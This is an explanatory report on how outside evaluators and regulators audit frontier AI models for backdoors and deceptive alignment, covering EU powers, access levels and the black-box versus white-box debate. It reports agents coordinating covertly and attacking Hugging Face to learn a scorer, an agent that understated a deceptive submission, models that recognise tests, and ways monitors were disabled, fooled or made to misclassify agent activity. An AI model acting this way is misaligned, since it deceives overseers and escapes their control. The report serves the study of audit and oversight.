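The EU's AI Act gives the European Commission powers over general-purpose models such as those behind ChatGPT and Claude. The Commission's AI Office enforces the Act's rules for these models.

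Under Article 91 of the Act, as adopted in 2024, the Commission can request the technical documentation that developers must keep, and any further information it needs to assess whether they comply. The documentation must cover where the training data came from, how the developer selected and filtered it, and how much compute the training took. It describes the training but does not include the logs or the data.

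Under Article 92 of the EU AI Act, the AI Office can evaluate a model itself if the information it has isn't enough to judge compliance, or if it needs to investigate EU-wide risks. It must first consult a board of representatives from the member states. To do the evaluation, the Commission can ask for access through an API, the interface that programs use to query a model, or through other suitable technical means, including source code. It can also appoint independent experts to carry out the evaluation. A developer that refuses access risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

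Source code is the only kind of inside access that Article 92 names, and it is an odd choice for finding a backdoor. Two language models with the same code can behave completely differently because their weights differ. If an attacker had written a signature checker into the weights, the code that runs the model would look normal. That code would expose a cruder trick, such as a program that intercepts certain requests before they reach the model. Training code would be more useful, since it could show where the random numbers used in training came from.

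The Act doesn't mention weights in this Article. The phrase about other technical means seems broad enough to cover them, or reading activations on the developer's own machines, but a company could dispute that. No one appears to have tested the question.

### Enforcement since August 2026

These duties have applied to new models since 2 August 2025, and developers of older ones have a transition period. The Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to Help Net Security's *EU begins enforcing AI Act, putting AI models under the microscope* (2026), the AI Office can now request documents, run evaluations, demand corrections and issue fines. *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (Stan, 2026) adds that the Commission can restrict access to a model.

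The AI Office has already used Article 91. Mondaq's *The European Commission’s First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* reports that the first requests for information went out on 29 August 2026, in two groups. One group required developers, reportedly including some of the most advanced, to answer questions about security, independent external evaluations, and how they monitor models already in use. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data.

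Accounts of the requests conflict on some points. Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* gives the date as 24 August. Arab 48's *قانون الذكاء الاصطناعي الأوروبي يدخل اختبار الإنفاذ العملي* (2026) reported on 11 October that the Commission was reviewing replies from more than 30 companies, some of them Chinese, but described the subject as safety and security. So it isn't clear how many developers had to answer questions about safety.

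It is also uncertain how binding the requests were. Mondaq calls such requests legally binding, but Mätzler reports that these were titled "Simple request for information". Mondaq explains that under other parts of the Act, companies don't have to answer a simple request but can be fined for a misleading reply. For general-purpose models, the Act as adopted allows a fine for failing to comply with an Article 91 request, which suggests that ignoring one would be unwise, whatever its title.

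None of these requests, as described, was for access to a model. There appears to be no public report that the Commission has used Article 92. On 11 September, after OpenAI's agents had caused several security incidents, a Commission spokesman warned that the Commission could evaluate models and, in extreme cases, restrict, withdraw or recall them. The warning did not start an evaluation. Cornelißen (2026) notes in *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* that the Commission hadn't previously mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents.

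The Commission could ask independent scientists to carry out an evaluation under Article 92. Verdict's *EC begins enforcement of AI Act transparency rules* describes a new panel of 60 of them that supports the AI Office. An alert from this panel is also one of the grounds for such an evaluation.

A developer may be able to avoid these powers by keeping a model out of Europe. The Act's duties apply to companies that place a model on the EU market. Mythos 5.1 was at first available only to selected US organisations, so the Commission might have had no right to evaluate it. In September the Commission wouldn't say which versions of the models involved in the incidents were available in the EU.

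### The institutes as defenders

The table shows what is publicly documented for closed frontier models. "Unknown" means that there appears to be no public record either way.

| Resource | UK AISI | US CAISI | EU AI Office |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unreleased models | Yes | Yes | Unknown |
| Safeguards off | Yes, cyber classifiers | Yes, reduced or removed | Unknown |
| Raw reasoning | Yes, for Astra | Unknown | Unknown |
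| Fine-tuning | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Activations or weights | Unknown | Unknown | Not named in the Act; no known request |
| Training information | Some security and classifier information; data and logs unknown | Unknown | Right to documentation; requests sent |
| Length of testing before release | Unknown | Unknown | Unknown |
| Basis of access | Voluntary | Agreements | Law, with fines |

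In the theorists' terms, AISI is a grey-box defender. CAISI also has more access than the public, but too little is known about it to classify it precisely. The extra access doesn't help either institute against the signature backdoor. A signature checker in the weights can run without appearing in the model's written reasoning, and switching off a classifier doesn't make a signature easier to forge. Access to raw reasoning is more useful against deceptive alignment, because the model may have to reason about whether it is being tested.

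The institutes are better placed to obtain clean data, because they can write their own test questions and have government experts grade the answers, including on weapons and hacking, where some of the relevant knowledge is secret. Someone who poisoned a developer's training data would have no control over these examples. But the examples are unlikely to contain the trigger, and it is unknown whether any institute has enough of them to represent ordinary use of a frontier model.

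The institutes have the least access to information about how models are trained. Even the EU's documentation would come from the developer, which matters if the developer is suspected of planting a backdoor. An institute that queries a model through the developer's servers can't be sure it is testing the model customers will get. It could send the same prompts to the public version after release and compare the answers, but this would miss a difference that appears only in response to a secret trigger.

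## What external evaluators and auditors are given

Private evaluators, such as research non-profits and consultancies, have even less power to insist on access than the government institutes. They can test an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, and Apollo Research describes the current arrangement as voluntary. Their access varies a lot between companies and models. In January 2026, two groups of researchers proposed scales for describing it, one based on how much an evaluator can see and the other on how little an auditor has to take on trust.

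### Three levels of access

*Expanding External Access To Frontier AI Models For Dangerous Capability Evaluations* covers tests for abilities such as hacking or helping to make weapons. It combines access to the model, information about the model and time for testing into three levels:

- **AL1** lets the evaluator query several snapshots, read raw reasoning, switch off the safety classifiers and use a version trained to answer harmful requests. The developer also outlines which dangerous topics the training data included, and allows at least 20 business days.
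- **AL2** adds fine-tuning on the evaluator's own data, control over how the model picks its words, the probability of each possible next token, and the classifiers' responses.
- **AL3** adds activations, gradients and training with an objective of the evaluator's choice. The developer also provides a detailed breakdown of the training data and how it filtered them, and allows more than 20 business days.

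The paper calls AL1 black-box, AL2 grey-box and AL3 white-box. Its definition of "black-box" is broader than the one in backdoor games. The UK institute's tests of Astra were also black-box by the paper's definition.

The token probabilities in AL2 can save a lot of testing. Suppose a model would start its reply to a prompt with "Yes" one time in a thousand. An evaluator who sees only outputs would need about 100,000 samples to estimate that rate with a standard error of 10% of its value, whereas one who sees the probabilities can read the rate from a single query. This helps an evaluator who already has the right prompt, but not one who is still looking for a trigger.

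AL3 would be the most useful level for finding a backdoor, although its listed access doesn't include a copy of the weights. A developer could keep the weights on its own servers and let the evaluator request activations and gradients through an interface. Gradients wouldn't help find the signature backdoor, but most of the checker still has to run on every input, so an evaluator might notice it by reading the activations.

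The EU's Code of Practice, a set of commitments that developers of general-purpose models can sign, calls for "appropriate" access and recognises three standards. The paper matches AL1 to best practice, AL2 to the state of the art and AL3 to more innovative methods. It puts white-box access beyond the state of the art because, as of January 2026, no outside evaluator had piloted it on a closed model.

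The evidence for calling AL2 the state of the art is fairly thin. Much of it is separate examples from 2022 and 2023 of companies offering token probabilities, fine-tuning or control over sampling. These examples don't show that any evaluator had all three at once on a new frontier model.

Evaluators did not even get the time that AL1 requires. Apollo Research and the UK institute had a week or less with Claude Sonnet 4.5, although the Code treats 20 business days as appropriate for most evaluations. No company appeared to have disclosed more about its training data than AL1 requires. The paper relies on public information, so some evaluators may have had more access than it records.

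### Four levels of assurance

Brundage and colleagues ask what an auditor could conclude if the company were careless or dishonest. They define four AI Assurance Levels (AALs), which cover the whole company as well as its models.

| Level | Duration | Access to models | Training information | What the auditor still assumes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AAL-1 | A few weeks | Queries to several versions, raw reasoning, classifiers off | The company's statements | The company's statements are largely true |
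| AAL-2 | Months | Adds scores for each possible next token | Samples of logs and records of how the company used its compute | The samples are typical and the company isn't actively deceiving the auditor |
| AAL-3 | Years | White-box access to all models | Detailed logs with cryptographic evidence of their origin | The monitoring works and at least one auditor is honest and competent |
| AAL-4 | Continuous | Includes inspecting the weights | Includes inspecting the training data | The hardware supply chain and the cryptographic tools are sound |

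An AAL-1 auditor can find dangerous abilities that show up in standard tests, but can't detect deliberate concealment. At AAL-2 the auditor also has to verify that the model it examined is the one the company deploys, and comparing answers to the same prompts isn't enough to establish that.

The cryptographic evidence at AAL-3 could expose a training run that the company had hidden. Neither this evidence nor repeating part of the training would reveal poisoned documents in the recorded data, so the auditor would also have to examine the data. Only AAL-4 explicitly includes this examination, though an AAL-3 auditor could presumably request the data, since it may examine any area of concern.

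Brundage and colleagues estimate, very loosely, that an AAL-1 audit would cost $300,000 to $600,000 and an AAL-2 audit $1 million or more. Audits at the top two levels could cost several million dollars a year. An AAL-2 auditor with a $1 million budget couldn't afford the $1.8 million of autoencoders for the imagined 120-layer model, even if the company provided the weights.

According to Brundage and colleagues, most outside assessments in January 2026 relied on the same access the public had. They were one-off exercises focused on single models, and the evaluators depended on the company's goodwill. The focus on single models is a particular problem for backdoors, because a company may run many snapshots, internal versions and versions customised for clients, and finding no backdoor in its flagship model is weak evidence about the others.

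Brundage and his co-authors count METR's review of Anthropic's report on sabotage risks among the first audits to reach AAL-1. METR is a non-profit that evaluates frontier models. They recommend AAL-1 as the minimum for frontier AI and AAL-2 as a near-term goal for the leading companies. Several of the co-authors work at METR and Apollo Research, so they know current practice first-hand, and their employers might benefit if auditing expanded.

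### Testing before a release

OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) reports that outside testers get early model snapshots before release and some of the company's own test results. Those working on biological and hacking risks tested models with and without safeguards, and several organisations could read the models' raw reasoning. OpenAI doesn't mention letting testers fine-tune its closed models or examine their activations.

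When OpenAI released its open-weight model gpt-oss, it fine-tuned the model itself to be as dangerous as possible, to see what a malicious user could achieve. Outside experts reviewed the method and results over several weeks, and OpenAI adopted some of their suggestions. OpenAI said that few organisations outside the big developers have the infrastructure for such experiments. The experts checked OpenAI's reasoning more than they independently tested the model, because they relied on OpenAI's results.

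OpenAI's contracts also restrict what testers can publish. According to the excerpts it has released, testers need written approval before publishing anything, and the outputs of unreleased models, including individual snapshots, are confidential. A tester who found signs of a backdoor in an early snapshot would need OpenAI's permission to publish them. OpenAI says it reviews publications for confidentiality and accuracy. It offers to pay all its testers regardless of their results, and some decline the payment.

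METR's *Featured Research* states that METR takes no payment for its risk assessments, although companies have given it access and free use of their models. *Expanding External Access* notes that when METR assessed GPT-5, OpenAI gave it an attestation that METR's findings didn't contradict OpenAI's own. Such an attestation is useful if the developer is honest, but an auditor who doubts the developer's honesty learns very little from it.

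The deeper access that Apollo Research had for its experiment on o3's reasoning came through a research partnership with OpenAI.

The Frontier Model Forum, the developers' industry body, recommends as a general principle in *Third-Party Assessments* (2025) giving assessors only the minimum information they need and protecting intellectual property such as training data and weights. Training data and weights are two of the resources that matter most in the theorems. The Forum accepts that the right access depends on the task, and that a version of the model with limited safety training can be helpful.

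### Internal models and internal monitors

Some of METR's work has gone beyond testing models before release. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including raw reasoning, and non-public information about how they use and monitor AI internally. METR assessed whether AI agents inside these companies could start a "rogue deployment", meaning a group of agents running without human knowledge or permission. It judged that they plausibly could start small ones, but not ones that would be very hard to shut down.

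The companies had no right to approve the public report, though they'd had that right in some earlier arrangements. But they could redact non-public information, and any of them could have withdrawn silently before approving the use of its information. A company that expected a damaging finding could therefore have left without readers knowing it had ever taken part.

METR acknowledges that it needs good relations with the companies and that this affected how hard it pushed back on redactions. It says it also left out some unflattering claims that were neither solidly defensible nor particularly relevant to its conclusions.

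One METR researcher also spent weeks inside Anthropic, with access to internal systems, testing the software that monitors AI agents for severe misbehaviour. METR's *June 2026 progress report* (2026) describes how the researcher acted as a misbehaving model and disabled or fooled the monitors. Like the UK institute's attacks on such monitors, this tested the company's defences rather than any particular model.

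The same report relies on information about how the companies built their models to conclude that each company's most capable model can't carry out long chains of step-by-step reasoning without writing them down. This is reassuring about deceptive alignment, because a model that had to plan an elaborate deception would probably leave some of the plan in its written reasoning. The signature backdoor needs no written reasoning, so this limit doesn't protect against it.

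The companies also told METR that they hadn't intentionally trained their models' reasoning to look legible. METR had to take that on trust, and a statement about intentions doesn't cover accidents like the one in Opus 4.6's training.

### Six days with the records of an attack

In July 2026, OpenAI ran tens of thousands of agents on ExploitGym, a collection of hacking challenges. The agents were supposed to work separately, but about 1,200 of them found a way to leave messages for one another in a shared store of software packages. About 700 of these then attacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts open AI models. The attack seems to have been mainly an attempt to learn how the challenges' automated scorer worked.

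Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* that OpenAI and two outside research groups all published their findings on 26 August. The outside investigators were two METR employees and one from Redwood Research, an AI safety non-profit. According to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026), they spent six days on OpenAI's premises over three visits. They received about 1,300 transcripts that included raw reasoning, as well as more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had exchanged. They also spoke to nine OpenAI researchers in some depth.

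They couldn't query the main model involved because OpenAI had deactivated and encrypted it after the attack. They also couldn't collect data from OpenAI's systems themselves, so they had to ask OpenAI for it, and OpenAI provided more several times.

The extra data changed some of the investigators' conclusions. On the first two visits they had only about 285 transcripts, which OpenAI had picked by searching for signs of the intrusion. On the third, OpenAI gave them 1,196, found by a simple search for agents that had used the message board. From these they learned that "PHASEONE" was the name of an agent, usually one that had organised much of the work. They had previously thought it was a stage in one of the agents' projects.

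To check whether the transcripts were complete, the investigators took a random sample of 100 messages and tried to find the action that had produced each one. They concluded that the agents in their transcripts were responsible for well over 95% of the activity on the board. This test is good for finding accidental gaps but weaker against a dishonest company, which could have removed the same agents from both the transcripts and the messages. The investigators saw no sign of redaction in the transcripts, but they relied on OpenAI's word that there was none.

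They also had more text than anyone could read. Many of the 1,300 transcripts ran to millions of tokens. If the average was three million, one person reading 250 words a minute would need nearly a century of full-time work to read them all. The investigators therefore relied heavily on agents running GPT-5.6 Sol, using about $400,000 of free credits from OpenAI. That is within the estimated cost of an entire AAL-1 audit.

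Sol had also taken part in the attack, along with other models. In one case, an agent had used stolen credentials to submit malicious code to Hugging Face under a harmless description, and the Sol agent that summarised the incident didn't make clear that the submission was deceptive. A second Sol agent suggested that the first might have overstated the problem, since the other attackers had approved the submission. The investigators found no case of Sol lying to them, but they aren't confident that they would have noticed. An auditor who suspects a developer of planting a backdoor would have more reason to worry about using that developer's model to search for it.

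OpenAI and the investigators agreed in advance on seven questions, one of them at OpenAI's request. The questions covered what the agents did and how they reasoned, but not how the behaviour had arisen in training or whether OpenAI's planned fixes would work. The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root cause investigations* describes the broader inquiry that METR proposed, which would try to trace misbehaviour to particular training runs. METR acknowledged that this could take weeks or months.

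An investigator would need those training records to tell a planted backdoor from a bad habit the model learned by accident in training. The transcripts could supply the labelled examples that Kaneko's method needs, which are hard to get. But the method also requires the training procedure and a copy of the base model, and this investigation included neither.

OpenAI could redact any non-public information from the public report. It allowed 30 direct quotations from the agents' reasoning, compared with more than 100 in the investigators' private report to OpenAI. METR states that the redactions removed nothing else important to its conclusions, except where the report notes this. It adds that it knew its treatment of OpenAI could discourage other companies from inviting investigators, and that this affected some of its drafting and redaction decisions.

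### Evaluators with desks at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, committed the company to hosting outside evaluators on a continuing basis. Under the pledge, quoted in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (SE Gyges, 2026), evaluators will get "employee-like access" and assess "training pipelines and processes" as well as finished models. OpenAI has promised a similar approach, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*.

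Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced on 15 October that a METR team had begun to receive this access. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that six METR employees have office space, company computers and access to internal systems roughly equivalent to that of Anthropic's own risk assessment teams. They cannot access customer data, legally privileged information or model architecture.

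Anthropic can't veto METR's findings about risks, incidents or the company's practices. It can require redactions in narrowly defined categories, and METR can publicly object to a redaction without revealing what it covers. In earlier negotiations, Reuters reports, both Anthropic and OpenAI sought significant control over what outside reviewers published.

Anthropic is developing three tiers of external evaluators, and METR is in the highest. Evaluators in the middle tier will receive less information but have similar publication rights. Those in the lowest will carry out narrow investigations and need approval to publish. SecureBio, a biosecurity non-profit, is in the lowest tier and is reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, Accenture's AI business, but that partnership is at an early stage and Faculty has more limited access.

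If Anthropic's risk teams can work with activations, METR's six may be able to as well. That would probably make them the first private evaluators known to have white-box access to a closed frontier model. But Reuters doesn't mention weights, activations or training data, so it isn't clear how much of the promise about training pipelines Anthropic has carried out.

The restriction on architecture could matter a lot. A defender needs the architecture as well as the weights to work out what a network computes. Some theorems apply only to networks with a particular structure, so a defender who doesn't know the structure can't tell whether they apply. METR's conclusion about step-by-step reasoning also depended on information about architecture.

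Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic* reports that Anthropic fears leaks because the evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details when the stakes justify it, subject to internal approval. It has also restricted access to the evaluators' work, so METR researchers on other Anthropic projects can't see it.

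SE Gyges argues that METR can't be a meaningful check on Anthropic, partly because it has too few people and no authority that Anthropic couldn't take away. METR acknowledges that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies, and that it shares a research centre with some of those employees. The October terms address part of Gyges's criticism, because METR can now publish unwelcome findings. But Anthropic still chooses its evaluators and, according to Clubic, concedes that its comparison between them and the examiners regulators place inside large banks is imperfect.

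| Evaluator | Time | Access | Training information | Publication |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's outside testers, on its 2025 terms | Varies | Early snapshots; fewer safeguards or raw reasoning for some | None mentioned | OpenAI must approve |
| METR at four companies, February to March 2026 | Four-week assessment window | Internal models with raw reasoning | Some statements by the companies | No veto, but companies could redact or withdraw |
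| METR and Redwood Research at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Six days | Messages and transcripts, but not the main model | Outside the agreed questions | OpenAI could redact |
| SecureBio at Anthropic, autumn 2026 | Not public | One chapter of a risk report under review | Not public | Anthropic must approve |
| METR at Anthropic, from October 2026 | Ongoing | Similar to the company's risk teams, without architecture | Promised, but extent not public | No veto, narrow redactions |

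### What the rules would secure

The EU Code of Practice is more specific about access than the AI Act. It applies to developers that have signed it and whose general-purpose models pose what the Act calls systemic risk. The Act's duties for these developers have been enforceable since August 2026.

According to Apollo Research, adequate access for in-house evaluators under the Code includes raw reasoning and, where appropriate, activations, gradients and the scores for each possible next token. *Expanding External Access* reports that, under the Code, evaluation teams should also receive training data and past test results if these suit the risk and the method of testing. Neither account mentions giving evaluators a copy of the weights or the logs needed to repeat part of the training.

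The access that outsiders can expect is less clear. *Expanding External Access* infers that they should receive at least AL1, partly because the Code requires developers to give outside evaluators raw reasoning and the least restricted versions of a model for monitoring after release. Under this reading, sharing activations is optional. The paper concedes that the Code is open to other readings, so a developer could argue for sharing less.

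Evaluators have also written their own standard, AEF-1. It sets minimum conditions for outside evaluations, including enough technical access for evaluators to assess what they are testing. It recommends giving evaluators information about the training process and data, and letting them fine-tune the model if customers can. Developers face no legal penalty for ignoring the standard.

New York's RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027. Brundage and colleagues compare the risks covered by that act, California's SB 53 and the EU Code. They class the sabotage of AI systems under information security, which they find all three cover fully. They class misalignment under unintended model behaviour, which they find the EU Code covers fully and the American laws cover only partly. A backdoor planted by an insider therefore falls more clearly within the American laws than deceptive alignment does.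 However, a rule that covers a risk doesn't by itself entitle an auditor to see the weights or the training records.

Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI signed the voluntary White House accord of September 2026. As Anthropic describes it, they pledged to partner with independent external auditors or evaluators, but the pledge does not specify access to weights or training records. A company could meet that wording by inviting six people to work alongside its risk teams, or by asking one organisation to review a chapter of a report.

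## The argument that black-box access is not enough, and the replies

The dispute over how much an auditor needs to see began long before the White House accord. In 2021, while lobbying the EU over its draft AI Act, Google claimed there would always be better ways to verify an AI system's performance than direct access to its source code, such as testing inputs and outputs. Casper, Ezell and colleagues (2024), in *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits*, call this claim unsubstantiated and argue that auditors need much more than inputs and outputs.

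### What queries miss

A model has too many possible inputs for anyone to try them all, so a black-box auditor has to guess which ones matter. Casper and colleagues argue that this makes queries unreliable for finding backdoors and other rare failures. They add that no finite number of queries can guarantee anything about a model without further assumptions.

Queries can still limit how often a model could be failing on ordinary prompts. If an auditor sends $n$ random ordinary prompts and sees no failure, it can be 95% confident that the failure rate on such prompts is below about $3/n$, or 0.03% for 10,000 prompts. That would be reassuring if the concern were that the model sometimes insults its users, but it doesn't rule out a backdoor whose trigger appears in one prompt in a trillion.

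A black-box auditor also can't test the parts of a system separately. If a dangerous request is refused, the auditor may not know whether the refusal came from the model or from a filter. A developer who knows the test questions can train the model to pass them without fixing the underlying fault. The auditor can't rely on the model's explanations either, because they often don't match how it reached its answer.

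Gradients make it much easier to search for harmful inputs because they show how a small change to each part of an input would affect the output. A black-box auditor has to estimate these effects by trial and error. For a small image of about 150,000 numbers, changing one number at a time would take about 150,000 queries, while an auditor with the weights can compute the whole gradient in a single backward pass. The advantage is smaller for text because words can't change by tiny amounts.

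An auditor with access to activations can also alter the model's internal state directly. This could set off a backdoor even if the auditor doesn't know the trigger. But it might push the model into a state that no real input could produce, so bad behaviour under this test doesn't prove that the model would behave that way in use. Fine-tuning can bring out dangerous abilities that safety training suppressed but didn't remove.

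Casper and colleagues' boldest claim is that a model's internals can provide evidence that a failure is absent. Their example is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. If a classifier couldn't tell from the activations whether the user was liberal or conservative, the model probably couldn't be adjusting its answers to the user's politics. This reasoning is sound, but the test would rarely be reassuring. A capable model's activations will usually encode a user's stated politics whether or not the model panders to the user, and where one classifier fails, a better one might succeed. An auditor looking for a cryptographic backdoor couldn't even train the classifier, because the auditor would have no examples of the trigger.

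### Information from outside the model

Casper and colleagues also ask for "outside-the-box" access, which covers the training data, code, documentation, details of how the developer uses the model, and the developer's own test results.

Part of the reason is efficiency. Fine-tuning a large model can depend on settings that its developer spent weeks or months finding, and an auditor without them would waste time or do the job badly. Auditors can also use the developer's test results to see which questions still need work. Other information can reveal problems that the finished model might not, such as poisoned examples in the training data or shortcuts in the record of the developer's decisions.

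They worry that a weak audit can be worse than none, since the public may trust a system more because someone has audited it. They therefore want every auditor to disclose what access they had. They also describe deeper access as necessary but not sufficient for rigour, because audits can fail for many other reasons.

### Evidence that has aged

Some of the evidence for this argument is now out of date. In January 2024, Casper and colleagues wrote that, as far as the public knew, every outside audit of a leading system had used black-box access. Since then, the UK institute has read Astra's raw reasoning and METR has worked inside Anthropic, although outside assessments still typically used ordinary queries at the start of 2026.

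The evidence on attacks includes experiments on GPT-4 and Claude 2, which are now several generations old. Researchers used an open model's gradients to create harmful prompts that also worked on these two closed models. That result was never strong support for giving auditors the closed models' weights, because the researchers found the weakness without them. It shows that white-box access to some model is useful, and anyone can get that by downloading an open model.

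The evidence on interpretability has become stronger since 2024, when Casper and colleagues could cite only early attempts to use sparse autoencoders on language models. Anthropic now uses such tools on frontier models before release.

*The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes a "solidified academic consensus" that deeper access allows more scrutiny. That consensus may rest on fewer independent researchers than the phrase suggests. Casper also co-wrote *Expanding External Access* and a September 2026 paper on evaluators inside companies, and three of the 2024 paper's authors worked at Apollo Research. Developers can agree that more access allows more scrutiny and still think its drawbacks are too great.

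### Models that recognise a test

In May 2026, Apollo Research and the AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit, made a newer argument based on evaluation awareness. If a model behaves differently when it recognises a test, more tests only produce more evidence about how it behaves in tests.

They cite the experiment on o3's reasoning and Anthropic's work on suppressing awareness. They also cite natural language autoencoders, whose descriptions showed signs of evaluation awareness 16% of the time, although the model never put it into words. They conclude that evaluators must assume evaluation awareness is always present and materially affects every black-box result.

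This claim goes beyond the evidence as a description of current models. The figures cited for Mythos Preview add up to awareness in only about 7% of turns, and suppressing awareness affected some kinds of misbehaviour only slightly. The claim is more defensible as a precaution, because a black-box evaluator cannot find out how much awareness affected a particular result.

Apollo Research and AVERI make three recommendations:

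1. Evaluators should receive, as a minimum, raw reasoning, fine-tuning, versions with fewer safeguards, all relevant tools, and activations.
2. If a developer suppresses awareness of testing in its own safety tests, outside evaluators should get a version of the model that lets them do the same.
3. Outside evaluators should have the same kinds of access as the developer's internal ones, unless the developer can show that this is unnecessary or that an alternative works as well.

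The o3 experiment required the model to continue from edited reasoning. The first recommendation doesn't name that kind of access, though such access might count as a relevant tool. The second makes the evaluator rely on the developer's method of suppression, which may work poorly or, if the developer is dishonest, not at all. An evaluator who could read and alter activations could build its own method from pairs of prompts, as Anthropic did.

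The third recommendation, parity, usefully puts the burden of proof on the developer. But it could reward companies for testing less, because a company that never examines its model's activations would only have to give evaluators the minimum access. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) instead defines parity as giving evaluators the same access as employees who assess similar risks or as senior alignment researchers, so a company couldn't reduce that access just by skipping a test. The company would also have to give a specific reason for refusing anything more.

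### The case for queries

The best argument for black-box access is that it lets auditors test the trained model people actually use by querying it. Cen and Alur (2024), in *From Transparency to Accountability and Back*, compare this to crash-testing a car. They consider giving auditors the training data, the training procedure or the model's architecture instead, and find that none of these determines how the finished model behaves. The same data and procedure can produce models that differ in accuracy and fairness.

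They conclude that black-box access is the minimum for a meaningful audit. It exposes few trade secrets, and an auditor can use it before release and to test situations that haven't yet arisen. It also works on any type of model, so a regulator can apply one standard test to many companies. The regulator can repeat that test when a company changes its architecture, whereas a white-box test may need rebuilding each time.

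One of their examples is a New York City law that requires bias audits of automated hiring tools. Queries suit these audits well because the law concerns how the tool scores groups of applicants overall, which a large sample can measure. A backdoor affects too few ordinary inputs to change such an average.

Cen and Alur also suggest treating an audit as a statistical test, in which the law presumes something about the system and whoever disputes that presumption bears the burden of proof. With the signature backdoor, the clean and backdoored models give the same answers to every query the auditor can construct, so the presumption decides the outcome before the audit starts. If the law presumes that the model is clean, the auditor can't use query results to show otherwise, and if it presumes a backdoor, the developer can't use them to clear itself.

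Another of their claims no longer holds up well. They say that people in a company's hiring department could hide their prejudices from an auditor, whereas a black-box audit of an AI system is guaranteed to be faithful to how the system would behave in practice. A model that recognises tests is more like the hiring department, because it can behave differently when it is audited. It would still respond in the same way to the same input, but a test that it can recognise isn't the same input as real use.

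Ordinary access has an advantage that Cen and Alur don't mention. An auditor can open an account under another name and send queries as a customer, so the developer can't easily give it a special version of the model. An auditor who asks for activations loses this advantage because it has to say who it is.

Cen and Alur accept that black-box access isn't always sufficient, and suggest adding grey-box access or information from the developer where an audit needs it. They therefore disagree with Casper and colleagues less than a reader would expect from the titles. But they think auditors often don't need the whole training pipeline, because an audit that has to work at scale can't be tailored to every system.

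### Theft, leaks and staff time

The main objection from developers and security specialists is that an audit could cause a worse problem than the one it was looking for. If someone steals the weights of a dangerous model from an auditor, the developer can't get them back, and the thief can remove the safeguards. Each extra copy is another target. If every organisation holding a copy had a 1% chance of losing it in a given year, ten of them would have nearly a 10% chance of at least one theft. (Nobody seems to know the true rate.)

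*Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) lists seven risks of outside access. Besides theft of the model, these risks include stolen login details, accidental exposure, access that continues after an audit has ended, and tampering with the model. The report is based on workshops held by RUSI, a British defence think tank, and Google supported the project.

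The risk of tampering matters particularly here because someone who gains the ability to alter a model could plant a backdoor in it. An auditor can largely avoid this risk by working on a separate copy that the developer destroys afterward, but that copy could be stolen.

RUSI still recommends that security concerns shouldn't impede evaluations that are critical for safety. Casper and Charnock, each writing with colleagues, argue that auditors needn't be riskier than a company's own staff, who know as much and may leave for a competitor. In the US, some senior bank examiners must wait a year before working for a bank they examined, and AI companies could put a similar clause in evaluators' contracts.

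The other burdens are harder to avoid. Charnock and colleagues expect companies to spend staff time on vetting, computers and supervised workspaces, although much of this overlaps with what they do for new employees. The relative burden is greater on evaluators, because few organisations can do the work. An audit also creates written evidence of a company's failings, which courts may demand. For example, a US federal court ordered Capital One to hand over a security consultant's report on a data breach. As long as audits are voluntary, only the companies that agree to them take on this risk.

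### Whether auditors could use the weights

Someone could accept every security measure and still doubt that auditors would learn much from white-box access. The experiments in AuditBench support this doubt, since some white-box tools produced false leads that lowered the auditor's success rate. Natural language autoencoders sometimes invent details. Casper and colleagues acknowledge that interpretability methods are imperfect and that nobody yet knows how to analyse a large model thoroughly. Their warning about false reassurance could also apply to white-box audits, since a clean report from someone who had "full access" may reassure the public more than it should.

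This is a good reason not to rely on interpretability alone, but a weaker reason to withhold the weights. Fine-tuning exposed Cedar in the sandbagging game without anyone understanding how Cedar worked. Microsoft's scanner checks for a few measurable signs of a backdoor and doesn't try to explain the rest of the model. Auditors also won't improve their methods on closed frontier models if they can never use those methods on such models.

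### Rooms and interfaces

Casper and colleagues propose that auditors could work with the weights in a secure room at the developer's offices. Other industries have similar arrangements, as when experts in US patent cases read an opponent's source code on the opponent's own secured computers. In *Securing External Deeper-than-black-box GPAI Evaluations* (March 2025), Tlaie and Farrell considered on-site evaluation the best format but not yet feasible. METR carried out its pilot at Anthropic a year later.

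An auditor on site can notice things it wouldn't have known to ask for. Charnock and colleagues describe a flaw that METR found in Anthropic's monitoring. Changing a single setting could cause an AI agent's activity to be misclassified, making the monitors much less likely to examine it. METR said the flaw was highly non-obvious to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure.

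An on-site auditor can also compare documents with what employees say and with what the systems do. But the auditor works on the developer's computers, so it has to trust that the files it sees there are genuine. Unannounced visits, an option Charnock and colleagues discuss, would make deception harder to prepare.

A developer can avoid visits by running approved computations on its own servers and sending the auditor the results. In one version, the auditor writes code and tests it on a mock model, and the developer then runs it on the real one. This works well for planned measurements but less well for finding something unexpected, such as a signature checker, because the mock model won't contain one and every new idea needs another round of approval.

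An interface can also leak the weights that it is supposed to protect. Suppose one step of the model multiplies a list of $n$ numbers, $x$, by a matrix of weights $W$ to give $y=Wx$. An auditor who sees both lists for $n$ different tokens can put the inputs side by side in a matrix $X$ and the outputs in a matrix $Y$. As long as no input is a combination of the others,

$$W = YX^{-1}.$$

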